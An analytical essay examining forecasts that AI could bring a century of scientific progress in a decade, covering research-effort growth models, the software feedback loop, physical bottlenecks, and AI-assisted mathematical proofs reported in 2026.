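The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Shah quotes on the interview site Thought Economics, describes a "telescoping of the future", in which developments that once seemed millennia away arrive soon after machines become superintelligent. Bostrom does not estimate how much faster progress would be. He argues that a superintelligence could quickly invent technologies that are physically possible. In an earlier essay, he gave examples such as building products atom by atom and copying human minds into computers. His claim therefore depends heavily on how much physically possible technology remains to be invented. It also leaves open how long it would take to build the factories after the inventing is done.

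#### Restatements in 2026

According to Techno-Science's *What if AI made researchers and engineers more indispensable than ever?*, Amodei extended his forecast in January 2026 from biology to scientific and economic progress in general. The article adds that turning a discovery into usable technology often takes years, so knowledge could accumulate faster than people can apply it.

Other forecasts are less specific about the speed. *A golden age of science is coming*, a post on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, predicted in October that the next few decades would be amazing for science, though AI might eventually run into diminishing returns. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) leaves open whether change will come explosively over months or slowly over decades.

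### A visitor from 1825

A century of progress in a decade may be too low an estimate. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that AI might bring many centuries of progress, or even a thousand years' worth, in a decade. He compared this to the situation of a medieval king who has to replace his bows and arrows with atomic weapons while coming to terms with being descended from monkeys.

The two centuries since 1825 are a better test of foresight than the last thousand years, because we know in detail what educated people in 1825 had read. That year, the Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in northern England, and Charles Babbage was building a machine to calculate mathematical tables.

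| Subject | What a well-informed person could have guessed | What nobody yet had the concept of |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Aeroplanes, since George Cayley had already set out the principles, and even satellites, since Newton had explained how a cannonball could circle the Earth | Space and time as a single thing that gravity bends |
| Communication | The electric telegraph, which André-Marie Ampère had proposed in 1820 | Radio waves |
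| Medicine | Painless surgery, since Humphry Davy had suggested using nitrous oxide in 1800 | Genes |
| Power | More efficient steam engines, whose limits Sadi Carnot had analysed in 1824 | Nuclear energy |
| Calculation | Machines that print accurate tables | One machine that can carry out any calculation |

Much has stayed the same. Pregnancy still takes nine months, people eat bread and live in brick houses, and families quarrel over wills. The British Parliament still meets at Westminster, American presidents serve four-year terms, and orchestras play Beethoven's Ninth Symphony, which was new in 1824. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics. People in 1825 already wanted to travel faster, send messages further and feel less pain, so the visitor would also understand what most of our inventions are for, though it would be much harder to explain how a phone works.

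Nearly all the concepts in the last column appeared between 1825 and 1925. By 1925 physicists knew about radio waves, relativity and the atomic nucleus, biologists knew about genes, and Babbage had long since designed a general-purpose calculating machine. A well-informed person in 1925 was therefore much better prepared for our world than one in 1825 was for the world of 1925. H. G. Wells had described "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel, and the American physicist Robert Goddard had discussed sending a rocket to the Moon in a 1919 paper.

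MacAskill and Moorhouse write that many of the major developments after 1925 "were not even close to foreseeable". That seems right about the transistor and the genetic code. It is wrong about the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, the most memorable events in their example. Both would have astonished people in the 1920s, but a reader of Wells and Goddard would have known what they were.

### What the comparison can be used for

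The last two centuries show that the amount of progress in a century varies. In Gordon's view, the hundred years from 1870 changed daily life more than the decades since, so the choice of century matters a lot. Progress within a century is also uneven. In the compressed decade, four years would hold 40 years of chip progress. Doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip would double 20 times, a millionfold increase. The Boeing 707 would enter service in the spring of 1928, bringing airliners to today's cruising speed, and apart from Concorde they would get no faster before 1935.

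An average over all fields can hide this unevenness. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the world could make a century's worth of progress in a decade even if medicine and particle physics stood still, provided fields such as mathematics and computer science advanced enough. Suppose ten fields count equally, and four advance by 250 years while the other six don't advance at all. The average is a century, but if the four are mostly theoretical, daily life might change much less than it did between 1925 and 2025.

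The list of developments since 1925 also mixes new inventions with the spread of older ones. It includes synthetic fertilisers, tractors and chemical weapons, but German factories were making synthetic fertiliser by 1913, farmers already had tractors, and armies used poison gas in the First World War. Inventions can take decades to spread. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, and only about half of American homes had electricity by 1925. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) finds that personal computers, the internet, smartphones and AI each spread faster than the one before, and that AI reached hundreds of millions of users within a few years. But most of those users already had a phone and an internet connection, and a new kind of power station would not have that advantage. If AI had done the research of 1925–2025 in ten years, laboratories in 1935 might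 have resembled today's, with most streets little changed since 1925.

The comparison helps readers imagine faster progress because it sets the speed of technology against familiar experiences, such as how long it takes to think over a hard decision. But it gives no evidence that the acceleration will happen, since a writer in 1925 could also have imagined the previous century compressed into ten years.

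The comparison with a century is most useful for measuring the amount of progress in a single field with an agreed unit, such as cancer deaths or the price of solar power. For science as a whole, the result depends on how much weight each field gets, and there are no agreed weights.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also intend it as a forecast, but they base it on their model of research effort, not on the events of 1925. They forecast how much progress there will be but say little about what it will consist of. They concede that their list of coming challenges leaves out technologies that nobody has imagined, which might be the majority. Unless they say how much each field counts, they could also have trouble establishing whether they were right. Amodei's forecast is easier to check because he names particular diseases. He predicts that doctors will be able to prevent or cure most cancers within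 ten years of the arrival of the AI he describes.

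## Whether AI could supply the research effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast on two growth rates. Human thinking work on research grows by about 4 percent a year. On the trends of early 2025, the amount AI systems could do was growing about 25-fold a year. Once AI could do as much of this work as people, a point they call parity, it would soon supply nearly all of the world's research effort. Whether that would produce a century of progress in a decade depends on how quickly extra effort loses its value and how much research needs things other than thinking.

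### How fast AI research effort is growing

AI companies use computing power, or compute, both to train a model and to run it afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse reach the 25-fold figure in three steps:

1. The compute used to train the largest models grew 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance threefold a year. Together that is 4.5 × 3 = 13.5, which they round down to 10.
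2. They assume that a tenfold gain in training also makes a model of fixed quality ten times cheaper to run.
3. The compute available for running models grew 2.5-fold a year.

If companies used all of these gains to run more copies of a model, the number of copies would grow 10 × 2.5 = 25-fold a year. Human research effort, growing at 4 percent a year, would take about 80 years to increase that much. The estimate does not include the option of running fewer but more capable models, or improvements made after the main training, such as teaching models to use tools. Including these improvements might raise the figure to 75-fold.

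Step 2 is the least certain. Falling prices support it. Running a model cost $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about 4 cents. But a footnote in the paper also gives a less favourable rule, under which halving the cost of running a model requires quadrupling the effective training compute rather than doubling it. A tenfold increase in that compute would then cut running costs only to about a third, and AI research effort would grow about 8-fold a year.

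The paper's conservative case assumes that AI reaches parity just as power shortages stop training runs from growing. Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year and the compute for running models doubles, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. (A later passage in the paper puts the low end at ten billion-fold, which doesn't match the ten million-fold figure.) Under the less favourable rule, the rise would be about 100,000-fold.

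Most of these trends have since held or sped up. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks computing, estimates that training compute is growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for progress in algorithms and data, with a range of 2 to 50. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and links between chips, grew 4.6-fold.

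The cost of running a model of fixed quality has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of quality, according to Epoch AI. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips, which are already included in the growth in capacity. Chips deliver 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, so the slowest fall, 9-fold, leaves a gain of about sixfold a year from software.

| Growth per year | Early 2025 trend | Conservative case | 2026 figures |
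|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5× | none | 5× |
| Algorithms | 3× | 2.5× | about 10× |
| Capacity for running models | 2.5× | 2× | 2.6× to 4.6× |
| AI research effort | 25× | 5× | 16× to 28×, using the slowest fall in cost |

These growth rates matter only once AI can do nearly all the thinking that research requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with the equivalent of 100,000 expert researchers, compared with about ten million people who do research today. If the AI workforce grew 25-fold a year, it would catch up in about 17 months. At fivefold a year, it would take just under three years. AI can't yet do nearly all of that thinking. When Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's work in November 2026, none met the standard it sets for employees. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected parity within two decades and thought it could come in a matter of years.

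### From effort to progress

To turn effort into progress, they use an equation that economists call an idea production function:

dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^(1−β)

*A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort, and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures *stepping on toes*, the loss from duplication and crowding when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is 0.5. The exponent β (beta) measures *fishing out*, which happens as researchers use up the easier discoveries. The larger β is, the more effort it takes to keep technology improving by the same percentage each year.

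MacAskill and Moorhouse take λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 from Bloom and colleagues' work on the American economy. Dividing the equation by *A* gives technology's growth rate, c·R^λ/A^β. For this rate to stay steady, R^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. So if effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 0.75 × 4/2.4 = 1.25 percent a year, or about 3.5-fold in a century.

#### The effort needed for a century in a decade

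A "century of progress" here means what people would achieve in 100 years if their research effort kept growing at 4 percent. Over that century, R^λ would grow by a factor of *e*^(4λ), and so would A^β. The equation also implies that A^β increases in proportion to the running total of R^λ. If effort instead grows at a steady continuous rate *G* for ten years, it produces the same progress when

*e*^(4λ) − 1 = (0.04/*G*) × (*e*^(10λ*G*) − 1).

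β has dropped out, because the steady growth before AI already shows how strong fishing out is compared with stepping on toes. For λ = 1, the left side is 53.6 and the solution is *G* = 0.68, so effort has to rise by *e*^6.8, or about 900-fold. The other column of this table shows how much effort would be needed if it jumped on the first day and then stayed constant.

| λ | Steady rise over ten years | Sudden jump, then constant |
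|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 900-fold | about 130-fold |
| 0.75 | about 2,700-fold | about 250-fold |
| 0.5 | about 27,000-fold | about 1,000-fold |

The required effort depends heavily on λ. Making progress ten times faster at a given level of technology requires 10^(1/λ) times as much effort, which is 10 times as much when λ is 1 but 100 times as much when λ is 0.5.

The earlier estimate of 320-fold, from Bloom and colleagues' data, assumed a sudden jump and no loss from researchers duplicating each other's work. Under the same assumptions, MacAskill and Moorhouse's numbers give 130-fold, because they imply that research productivity falls by 4 percent a year instead of 5.1 percent.

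*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives about 600-fold, even though it uses λ = 0.75. The footnotes explain the difference. They assume that effort jumps 21.5-fold at once, which makes progress ten times faster, and then grows by 40 percent a year to keep it there:

21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620.

But ten years of 4 percent growth compound to about 49 percent, not 40. Correcting that raises the answer to about 1,200. Replacing the sudden jump with a steady rise brings it to 2,700, because less of the work gets done early in the decade. According to the footnotes, the jump lowers the figure, and a numerical check gives growth of around 100 percent a year, or about 1,000-fold over the decade. The exact solution to the equation gives about 80 years of progress for that much effort.

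#### Three hundred years in a decade

These corrections matter little if effort rises ten million-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that this would produce more than 300 years of progress and raise the level of technology about 50-fold. Calculating in yearly steps gives almost the same result, 49-fold. But effort grows fivefold within each step, so yearly steps are too coarse. The exact solution is

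A^β rises by a factor of 1 + (0.04/1.61) × (10^7)^0.75 ≈ 4,400.

With β = 2.4, technology improves about 33-fold, equal to what 280 years at the old rate would bring. The pace of progress would exceed ten times the old rate a little over two years after parity.

λ strongly affects how much effort a century of progress needs, but it has a much smaller effect on how much progress the conservative case's ten million-fold rise in effort would produce. That rise would produce about 310 years of progress if λ is 1 and 220 years if it is 0.5. It would produce less than a century only if λ were below about 0.27. Each additional unit of effort adds less progress than the last. In the aggressive case, effort rises a hundred trillion-fold, ten million times the rise in the conservative case, but this produces only about 660 years of progress.

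#### Whether λ stays the same

The paper cites some evidence that λ is above 0.5. It also cites a 2024 study suggesting that about half of the apparent crowding occurs because the ablest people tend to become researchers first, so each expansion brings in less able researchers. Copies of an AI system would not be less able than the original, so λ might be closer to 1 for AI.

All of this evidence comes from periods when research effort grew slowly. The economist Phil Trammell objects in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that a constant λ allows progress at any speed, given enough researchers. In his example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design changes, test them and then build on the results. AI copies may also think too much alike. Trammell suggests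 that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

Researchers can learn to divide their work better, for example by building simulators that let them test many changes at once. In Trammell's model, progress depends on whether these methods improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows. If they do, the usual results hold. If they improve more slowly, automating research might still speed up progress, but the pace might not keep rising.

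MacAskill and Moorhouse tried a pessimistic version themselves, in which every tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the pace. A ten-million-fold increase then makes progress about 13 times faster. They admit that their case "no longer seems clear" on this assumption, especially once fishing out is included. If effort rises steadily over the decade, the pace averages only about seven times the old one, which gives about 70 years of progress even without fishing out. This assumption threatens their forecast more than any error in the 600-fold figure, because extra computing power does little to overcome it.

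### The software feedback loop

AI research effort could grow faster than these trends if AI systems improved AI software and the better systems then improved it further, a process called the *software feedback loop*. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that a company can use improved software in research almost at once, whereas better hardware depends on manufacturing and construction that take years.

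Most inventions that help researchers don't start such a loop. After 1959, the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier, must have saved Xerox's own engineers some time and so helped them design the next copier, but the gain was tiny and soon faded. The gains from automating AI research could fade too. The first automated researchers might build successors that perform twice as well, but those successors might then manage only a 1.5-fold improvement, with later gains smaller still.

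For the loop to speed up, each doubling of research effort must produce more than a doubling of software efficiency. The idea production function shows why. Let *S* be software efficiency, measured by how much research a chip can do, and let *K* be a fixed stock of chips. Research effort is then *K* × *S*, and efficiency grows at the rate

c·(K·S)^λ / S^β = c·K^λ·S^(λ−β).

Every improvement raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β, and lowers it if λ is smaller. Economists usually express this in terms of the return to research, *r* = λ/β, which has to be above 1 for growth to accelerate.

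If λ is 1, β is 0.8 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, each later doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before, and the tenth takes about three and a half months. If β is 1.2 instead, each takes 15 percent longer than the one before, and the tenth takes about three and a half years. For the American economy as a whole, *r* is only 0.75/2.4, or about 0.3, so the loop depends on AI software being much easier to improve than technology in general.

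#### Estimates of the return

In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse thought the chance that the loop would speed up was roughly even. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, compared the growth of AI software efficiency with the growth of the staff and compute that OpenAI used from 2022 to 2025. Using continuous rates, and giving compute two thirds of the weight, they had

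*r* ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

The return of 1.1 assumes that software improves threefold each year. Epoch AI's newer guess is tenfold, which would raise the return to about 2. But inside the loop, only the supply of researchers grows, not the compute for experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this cuts the effective return to a third, which would put it below 1 in both cases, at about 0.3 with threefold improvement and 0.7 with tenfold.

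Some of the measured software progress may also have depended on larger training runs. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6 times as efficient in a small training run but 26 times as efficient in a run with 30 times the compute. If many improvements work like this, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would find it harder to repeat past progress. The author now considers a self-sustaining loop less likely, but still gives about a 15 percent chance that software could improve 100,000-fold in a year.

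Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating AI effort as a single quantity, because this would imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore distinguishes efficiency, or how much work AI can do with a given amount of compute, from capability, or the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, whereas if only capability improves, the same compute has to be spread over more work.

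He estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and both must exceed 1. The ranges are wide, from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. In his simulations, the loop sustained itself 49 percent of the time. It never did so in the fifth of cases where efficiency grew slowest, but did 85 percent of the time in the fifth where efficiency grew fastest. His model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so 49 percent is probably too high if those shortages are severe.

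Even a return above 1 would not make AI infinitely capable. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that each new AI system takes time to produce. If each generation takes six months and is ten times as capable as the last, capability rises a hundred million-fold in four years but stays finite. In the standard equations, capability becomes infinite at a particular date, which can happen only if the time between generations shrinks towards zero. Ord doesn't think anyone in the field literally expects this.

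There are signs that AI is already speeding up AI research. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month. But this measures how much work they give to AI, so it is only weak evidence of how much their research has improved.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument doesn't require the loop. Their conservative case assumes that there isn't one and still reaches about 280 years of progress. Without the loop, their aggressive case fails, and AI might reach parity more slowly.

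### Scarce inputs

So far the model includes only the thinking involved in research. But researchers also need laboratories, materials, test subjects and people to carry out experiments. If thinking becomes abundant and these do not, they may limit the result.

In 2019 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed this problem by dividing production into many tasks, some of which machines can do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, develop the idea with this formula for total output *Y*:

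Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task with unlimited output adds zero to the sum. If every task but one had unlimited output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task. Jones and Tonetti call tasks that limit output in this way "weak links". *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

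The same formula works for research, with thinking *C* and physical inputs *P*. MacAskill and Moorhouse use American data in which labour accounts for about 70 percent of spending on research and development, so thinking can have a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs 0.3. If σ is 0.5, research effort is

R = 1 / (0.7/*C* + 0.3/*P*).

Both inputs start at 1. If thinking rises tenfold and physical inputs stay the same, effort rises to 1/(0.07 + 0.3), or 2.7. If thinking becomes unlimited, effort reaches 1/0.3, or 3.3, and can go no further. A larger σ gives very different results:

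| Thinking rises by a factor of | Research effort if σ = 1 | if σ = 0.83 | if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 630 | 85 | 3.3 |
| 10 million | 79,000 | 260 | 3.3 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 410 | 3.3 |
| Years of progress in ten, conservative case | about 170 | about 73 | about 18 |

The last row puts these levels of effort into the idea production function with λ = 0.75, with thinking growing fivefold a year and physical inputs constant. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for physical inputs in a footnote, but they assume that σ is 1, which means extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of equipment, though it takes more and more thinking to do so. They conclude that about 10,000 times the thinking would be enough for a century of progress in a decade, which is also what their 600-fold figure implies (600^(1/0.7) ≈ 9,300). With a steady rise, the requirement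 is about 80,000-fold, still far below ten million. But if σ is 0.83, their conservative case produces less than a century of progress, and if σ is 0.5, it produces less than two decades.

#### How easily thinking replaces other inputs

The forecast therefore depends more on σ than on how fast AI effort grows, and nobody knows what σ is for research. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for labour and capital in the American economy. Tadepalli uses 0.61 for the tasks within AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses two models to estimate how easily researchers and compute can replace each other in leading AI companies. Researchers and compute are good substitutes in one model but can hardly replace each other at all in the other.

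Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a σ of about 0.83 for AI research, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. That is lower than the 410 in the table because the limit also depends on the weights given to thinking and compute. With weights of 0.5 each, it would be 2^5 = 32.

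Estimates from the whole economy may be too pessimistic, because they describe how well people manage with current tools and methods. If robots could run experiments, some of the physical work would also become abundant. Aghion, Jones and Jones found that explosive growth is possible if machines take over every task in producing both goods and ideas. But machines have to take over nearly all of these tasks before growth rises much.

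Jones and Tonetti simulated how long AI might take to accelerate growth in the American economy. When AI continued the pattern of past automation, growth rose slowly, reaching only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. When the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry has, income became infinite in the model, but not until around 2060. These results are preliminary and concern income, and science could move faster than the economy, but they show how much a few slow tasks can delay an acceleration.

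#### The replies

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that physical limits would slow progress but argues that they probably wouldn't prevent a century of progress in a decade. One reason is that abundant AI thinking would make experiments more productive. If laboratory time were scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing the best experiments and analysing the results. AI systems could also study old data that people never had time to examine properly.

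In the formula, an experiment that teaches researchers ten times as much counts as ten experiments. With σ at 0.5 and unlimited thinking, ten times today's effective physical inputs would produce about 55 years of progress in a decade. A century of progress in that decade would take about 76 times today's inputs from the start. If the world ran four times as many experiments, each would have to be 19 times as informative as today's. That might be possible where most experiments are badly chosen, but is less likely where researchers already plan each one carefully.

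MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect more experiments. With AI doing the thinking, people who now work at desks could move to laboratories, under AI direction if necessary, until robots took over the lab work. This would help most where workers are scarce and less where equipment is scarce, since someone has to build the equipment first. It would not shorten long experiments.

Another reply is that simulations could replace many experiments, for example in materials science, robotics, or studies of how a drug moves through the body. If simulations cut the weight of physical inputs from 0.3 to 0.15, the limit on research effort at σ = 0.5 would double from 3.3 to 6.7. That would help but is far from enough for a century of progress in a decade. Researchers also need real measurements to check simulations, especially when they study something nobody understands yet.

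Their last reply repeats the earlier point about averages, that fast fields can make up for slow ones. But a footnote adds that when a sector becomes much more productive, it can shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did, so its later improvements count for less in the total. The reply also works best when fields are independent. Mathematicians can prove a theorem without waiting for a clinical trial, but a new medicine needs chemistry, animal tests, human trials and a factory, so better chemistry alone won't get it to patients.

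## Where thinking is enough and where experiments set the pace

Mathematicians can test an idea at their desks, while heart specialists may have to follow thousands of patients for years. If AI makes thinking abundant, mathematics should speed up long before medicine, as it did in 2026.

| Field | How researchers test an idea | Usual time for one test |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Check each step of a proof | Minutes to days by computer |
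| Computing and AI | Run the program | Seconds to months |
| Chemistry and materials | Make a sample and measure it | Days to weeks |
| Cell and animal biology | Grow cells or raise animals | Days to years |
| Medicine | Treat patients and compare them with others | Months to years |
| Particle physics at higher energies | Build a new accelerator | Decades |

Fundamental physics belongs at both ends of this list. Its theorists need little more equipment than mathematicians do, but they can't test some of their theories without a new accelerator. The Large Hadron Collider produced its first high-energy collisions about 15 years after CERN approved it.

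### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model needed only a straightforward query. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* credits 10,000 AI agents. If they all worked throughout, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, which would take one person about 440 years of full-time work. An agent may accomplish much less in an hour than a mathematician does, but no university could put 10,000 people on one problem for four days.

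The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis are two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of the seven since 2000.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 455,052,511 prime numbers below ten billion. A smooth formula called the logarithmic integral estimates the number at about 455,055,615, so it is wrong by about 3,100. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. If he was right, the formula's error for the primes below *x* can never exceed

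√*x* · ln *x* / (8π)

for any *x* above 2,657. For ten billion this is about 92,000. If even one zero lay elsewhere, the error would eventually break this limit.

In August 2026 Anthropic asked a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but obtained a new result on a related problem. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, then worked with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's description of the method, which descends from one that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for number systems built from polynomials.

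Stepanov limited the number of solutions an equation can have by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a triple zero at every solution, there are at most four solutions. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Claude suggested imitating repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. To handle the primes up to *X*, the chain needs about √*X* links, or 100,000 links for the primes up to ten billion.

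Alpöge chose the approach, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* quotes a footnote in which he admitted he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

Alpöge published the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel tests every step against the rules of logic. Because the kernel could have a bug, programmers have written several versions of it in different languages, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. A checker can confirm only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so someone must also check that the statement is the right one. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of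 the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools compared the statement with the standard version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the proof the day after its release.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the result, said mathematicians knew the proof was correct but didn't know what it was. They have since made quick progress in understanding it. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau of Anthropic and his colleagues, again using Claude, cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then explained the main argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to build objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. These properties conflict because a whole number divisible by 2^100,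 for example, can't be smaller than 2^100 unless it is zero.

On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, posted a six-page note, written with help from ChatGPT. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), she takes a weighted sum over certain primes and samples it only at fourth powers: 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. A single zero in the wrong place would push the running total of these samples past a certain limit, so if the total always stays within the limit, the Riemann hypothesis is true. Her note proves this link, but readers still depend on the Lean code for the proof that the total stays within the limit.

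#### Yang–Mills and other results

Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, among other things. Physicists have used it successfully for decades, but nobody had shown that its equations define a consistent theory without simplifying approximations. Proving this is the existence half of another Millennium problem. The other half, the "mass gap", is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

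According to an OpenAI statement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), the company's models wrote a proof of existence on 9 September and finished translating it into Lean on 16 October. OpenAI announced the result ten days later. On 10 November, two months after the models wrote the proof, a committee of five outside physicists said they were satisfied that the code proves the right statement, though they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version.

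The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture came faster. The conjecture concerns yes-or-no questions about a large body of data. It implies that, for most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer them with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider's November 2026 article *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* reported that a start-up called Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean certified the proof, and Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, wrote the same month in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had gone through and understood it.

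On 2 December Google DeepMind proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Ordinary whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this isn't true in some larger number systems. Among numbers of the form *a* + *b*√−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). An object called the class group measures how badly unique factorization fails in a system, and in the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often each kind of class group should occur. Radar Digital's December 2026 report, *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*, says the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of AI agents that used an internal version of Gemini 4, and that a computer checked the main theorems.

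On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about which formulas computers can evaluate efficiently. This is also an example of stepping on toes, because one of the two efforts added much less than it would have alone.

The next day OpenAI published an algorithm that improves on the fast Fourier transform, which engineers use to process sound, images and radio signals. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives the number of steps as roughly *n*√(log *n*) instead of *n* log *n*. For a million data points, the base-2 log is about 20, so the new method would need about 4.5 times fewer steps, all else being equal. Other factors usually differ, so engineers will have to test whether it is faster on real chips.

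#### Whether anyone expected this

Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. In August, Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof than a week before. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted date was in the 2040s in July and still 2035 a week before the announcement, though Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date. Thirty-five days before the proof, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested 2050. Superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Claude put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05 percent.

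Matt Schwartz did much better. In December 2024 he bet the mathematician Daniel Litt, at even odds, that a proof would appear by the end of 2026, and he won $200.

As with the Mathematical Olympiad, forecasters predicted the event but got the date wrong. Everyone knew what a proof would establish, and most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis. But, as Popper's argument would suggest, nobody had predicted the method, a chain of √*X* theta lifts.

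The Yang–Mills result is less surprising in hindsight, since it builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official problem, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that the programme had no obvious insurmountable obstacles but was very complicated, and that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, a shortage of people to do the work delayed the proof by thirty years, and Karnofsky's argument depends on this kind of scarcity.

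#### Known ideas or new ones

In March 2026 Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. From what Rubinstein and others have explained so far, the proof contains a new connection between the primes and part of the theory of elliptic curves. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*) that, at first glance, the proof uses "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version, which combined things people had already toyed with. His colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to tell how much of the proof was deep new theory and how much used existing techniques.

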